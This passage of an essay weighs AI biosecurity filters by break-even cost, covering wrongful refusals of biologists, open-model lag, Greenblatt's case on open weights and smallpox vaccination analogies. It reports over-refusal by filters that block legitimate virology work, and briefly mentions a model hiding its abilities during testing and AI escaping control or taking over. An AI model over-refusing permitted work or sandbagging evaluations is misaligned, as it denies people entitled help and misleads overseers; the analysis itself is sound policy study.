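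These error rates can go into the break-even rule. Suppose people send a model a billion harmless biology questions a year, and each wrongful refusal costs $20 in lost time. The specialised filter wrongly refuses 1.0% of them, which costs $200 million, and the general filter refuses 11.3%, which costs $2.26 billion. If either filter would prevent half of 12,000 deaths, both pass easily. If the uplift is a hundred times smaller, the break-even limit is about $500 million, so only the specialised filter passes.

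An average of $20 may hide the most important losses, because a few refusals could matter far more than the rest. Suppose a safeguard prevented 6,000 deaths a year but delayed by two months a treatment that would save 36,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to 6,000 deaths, so the safeguard would save nobody on balance that year. We can't tell from benchmarks how often such delays happen, because benchmarks count refusals. The possibility should be investigated, but it is no better established than a catastrophic attack.

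Biodefence makes the problem harder because developing some vaccines requires growing the pathogen they protect against, as Constantin points out. A filter that blocks virology may therefore block the people trying to reduce deaths from an epidemic, and the calculation should include the deaths they would have prevented. Suppose epidemics of all kinds kill an average of a million people a year, and unrestricted use of a model would help scientists reduce that by 0.5%. Blocking all virologists would then lead to 5,000 more deaths a year. If the block prevented 6,000 deaths a year from attacks, it would just be worthwhile, before counting any other harms. If the scientists could have reduced deaths by 1%, the block would lead to 10,000 more deaths a year and do more harm than good. Giving vetted scientists access could preserve most of the benefit in either case, provided that approval is quick.

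### When an open model catches up

If an unrestricted equivalent of a model becomes available after four months, even a perfect restriction prevents only about a third of a year's added harm, or 4,000 of the 12,000 deaths. A restriction that prevents half of those 4,000 deaths saves 2,000 lives, worth about $17.5 billion.

A safeguard can be equally good value even if its benefit is shorter. If the developer lifts the restriction when the open model arrives, the cost ends too, and the break-even limit is still about $4.4 billion for each month that the restriction works. The length of the benefit matters more for safeguards with a large initial cost, such as a vetting programme that takes a year to set up, and for restrictions that stay in place after their benefit ends.

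How far open models currently lag behind closed ones is uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* describes a close race in 2025. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models early in the year, new closed models moved ahead months later, and a DeepSeek update soon brought its open model close again. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the best open models about 15% behind closed ones in performance, but a percentage gap doesn't convert directly into months. Both comparisons concern general ability.

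Four months is therefore only an assumption for biology. The lag could be longer if developers remove virology from the training data of their open models, or shorter if users train those models further on biology. An assessor could measure the lag by running the same biology tests on each new open model and recording when one matches the score of a particular closed model. This measurement would still leave out the effect of better instructions or tools on what people can do with the model.

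If every leading developer keeps restricting its newest model, attackers are limited to open models a few months behind, and each new level of danger is delayed by that long. The delay is most useful if governments spend it strengthening other defences. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a forum post, argues for concentrating on physical checkpoints, partly because their effectiveness depends less on whether models are open.

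### Greenblatt's case for tolerating open weights

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year. He gives this estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. His baseline is a world where nobody publishes the weights of such models and closed models have good safeguards. He still thinks the benefits of releasing the open models probably outweigh the harms, because he is more worried that much more powerful AI systems will later escape human control.

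Greenblatt's estimate comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%", though one commenter thought 0.1% seemed too low. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total of about 100,000 would require either an increase of about 0.33 points or a substantial contribution from deadlier events. His total is about twice the rough mean of 50,000 from Righetti's inputs, a small difference given how uncertain both are.

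Greenblatt values each life lost at $1 million to $10 million, including some wider economic damage, which puts the annual harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To match that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same model in closed form, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits are that large. He would oppose release if he applied only the break-even rule.

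His view changes when he includes the risk of AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their inner workings, which could help make later systems safer. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects AI takeover and other AI risks to kill about 20% of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion people. If a year of open release caused 100,000 deaths, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused by reducing that larger toll by about 0.006%.

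That makes the benefit plausible but impossible to measure. Open weights could just as easily raise the larger toll by 0.006%, because, as Greenblatt acknowledges, they also help outsiders make AI more powerful. That would double the expected deaths from open weights to 200,000 a year. His conclusion therefore depends on his judgement that the help to safety research outweighs the help to everything else.

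One objection to that judgement was that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, so companies could publish small models, cheaply remove biology from their training data, and keep most of the research benefit. The response was that researchers do use some larger models and will probably use more as the tools improve, and that a medium-sized model can come close to the best ones, which weakens the distinction between small and large models.

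Another commenter doubted the death toll, arguing that terrorists already have many ways to kill large numbers of people cheaply, yet few try. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. He also worried that a widely reported first attack could inspire others. In a third reply, a commenter suggested that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, then spread out of control after its developer published it. In that case, open release would increase the risk that Greenblatt hopes to reduce.

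Greenblatt thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against open release, but he doesn't campaign for it himself. He calls releasing such a model a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body has made the decision. He wants developers of open models to test them properly, remove virology from the training data and support better screening of DNA orders. He also thinks the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access seems the better option, since it could provide much of the research benefit without the deaths.

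He also expects open release to become harmful once models can copy themselves and survive without human help, or can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. His 2025 argument may therefore not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

### The smallpox vaccination decision

American officials faced a similar trade-off in 2003, when they were considering whether to vaccinate people against smallpox in case of an attack. The vaccine occasionally kills. *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003) estimated that vaccinating health workers in advance would cause 25 deaths nationally, and vaccinating the public 482. Vaccination was nearly certain to cause deaths, but its benefit depended on an attack that might never happen.

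Bozzette and colleagues calculated how likely an attack would have to be for vaccination to prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused. They divided the deaths the vaccine would cause by the deaths it would prevent in an attack, which did not require knowing the actual chance of one. For health workers, the threshold was 0.2% for the largest attack they modelled and 22% for a much smaller one. Dividing the 25 deaths from vaccinating health workers by these thresholds implies that vaccination would prevent about 12,500 deaths in the largest attack and 114 in the smaller one. Bozzette and colleagues favoured vaccinating health workers unless the chance of any attack was very low, but favoured vaccinating the public only if a national attack, or several attacks, seemed likely. Health workers would be disproportionately exposed in an outbreak, so vaccinating them offered a large part of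 the benefit for few deaths. A narrow filter might similarly offer much of the benefit with little harm.

A developer can reverse its own calculation in the same way. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of the added deaths breaks even at about 230 added deaths a year. The developer then only has to judge whether the true number is above or below 230, which is easier than estimating it.

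The smallpox analysts had decades of records on the vaccine's side effects, but nobody has comparable records of what biologists lose when an AI model refuses to help. Officials could keep the vaccine in storage and use it later. Thomas Mack, whose article NATAP summarised alongside the analysts' work, preferred to vaccinate after an attack. A developer that hosts its own model can similarly prepare a stricter filter and switch it on if the evidence changes.

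### Who bears the costs and who bears the risks

A policy can be worthwhile for society even if its risks outweigh its benefits for the individuals it affects. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), an analysis from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, considers the vaccine from an individual's point of view. If there is a 1-in-10 chance of an attack causing 1,000 initial cases in a population of 280 million, a person's chance of being one of them is 1 in 2.8 million. The analysis finds that serious harm from the vaccine was more likely than smallpox at those odds. Someone could sensibly refuse it for that reason, even though vaccination also protects other people.

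Restrictions on AI divide costs and risks even more unevenly. The developer gets the revenue from a release, while those who might die in an epidemic live all over the world, many in countries with weak health services and no say in the decision. This gives the developer a reason to protect the public too little. But the developer may also restrict biology too much, because a company that earns most of its money from programmers loses little by turning biologists away. Neither incentive reflects the costs and benefits to society, which the break-even rule requires.

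The people a safeguard hinders are also easier to identify than those it saves. Unutmaz could tell a reporter what he had lost, and he objected that "one company can decide what questions we are allowed to ask". Nobody can identify a person who is alive because a filter worked. Developers are therefore likely to hear far more about excessive restrictions than about weak ones, though the complaints are still useful evidence of how restrictions hinder people.

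Some of the burden is avoidable. A developer can give wrongly blocked users a quick appeal and help small laboratories and scientists in poorer countries qualify for vetted access. Governments could pay for DNA screening, since the public gets most of the benefit. Scientists also benefit from preventing an attack. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that a single disaster would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine, and that rebuilding it would take years.
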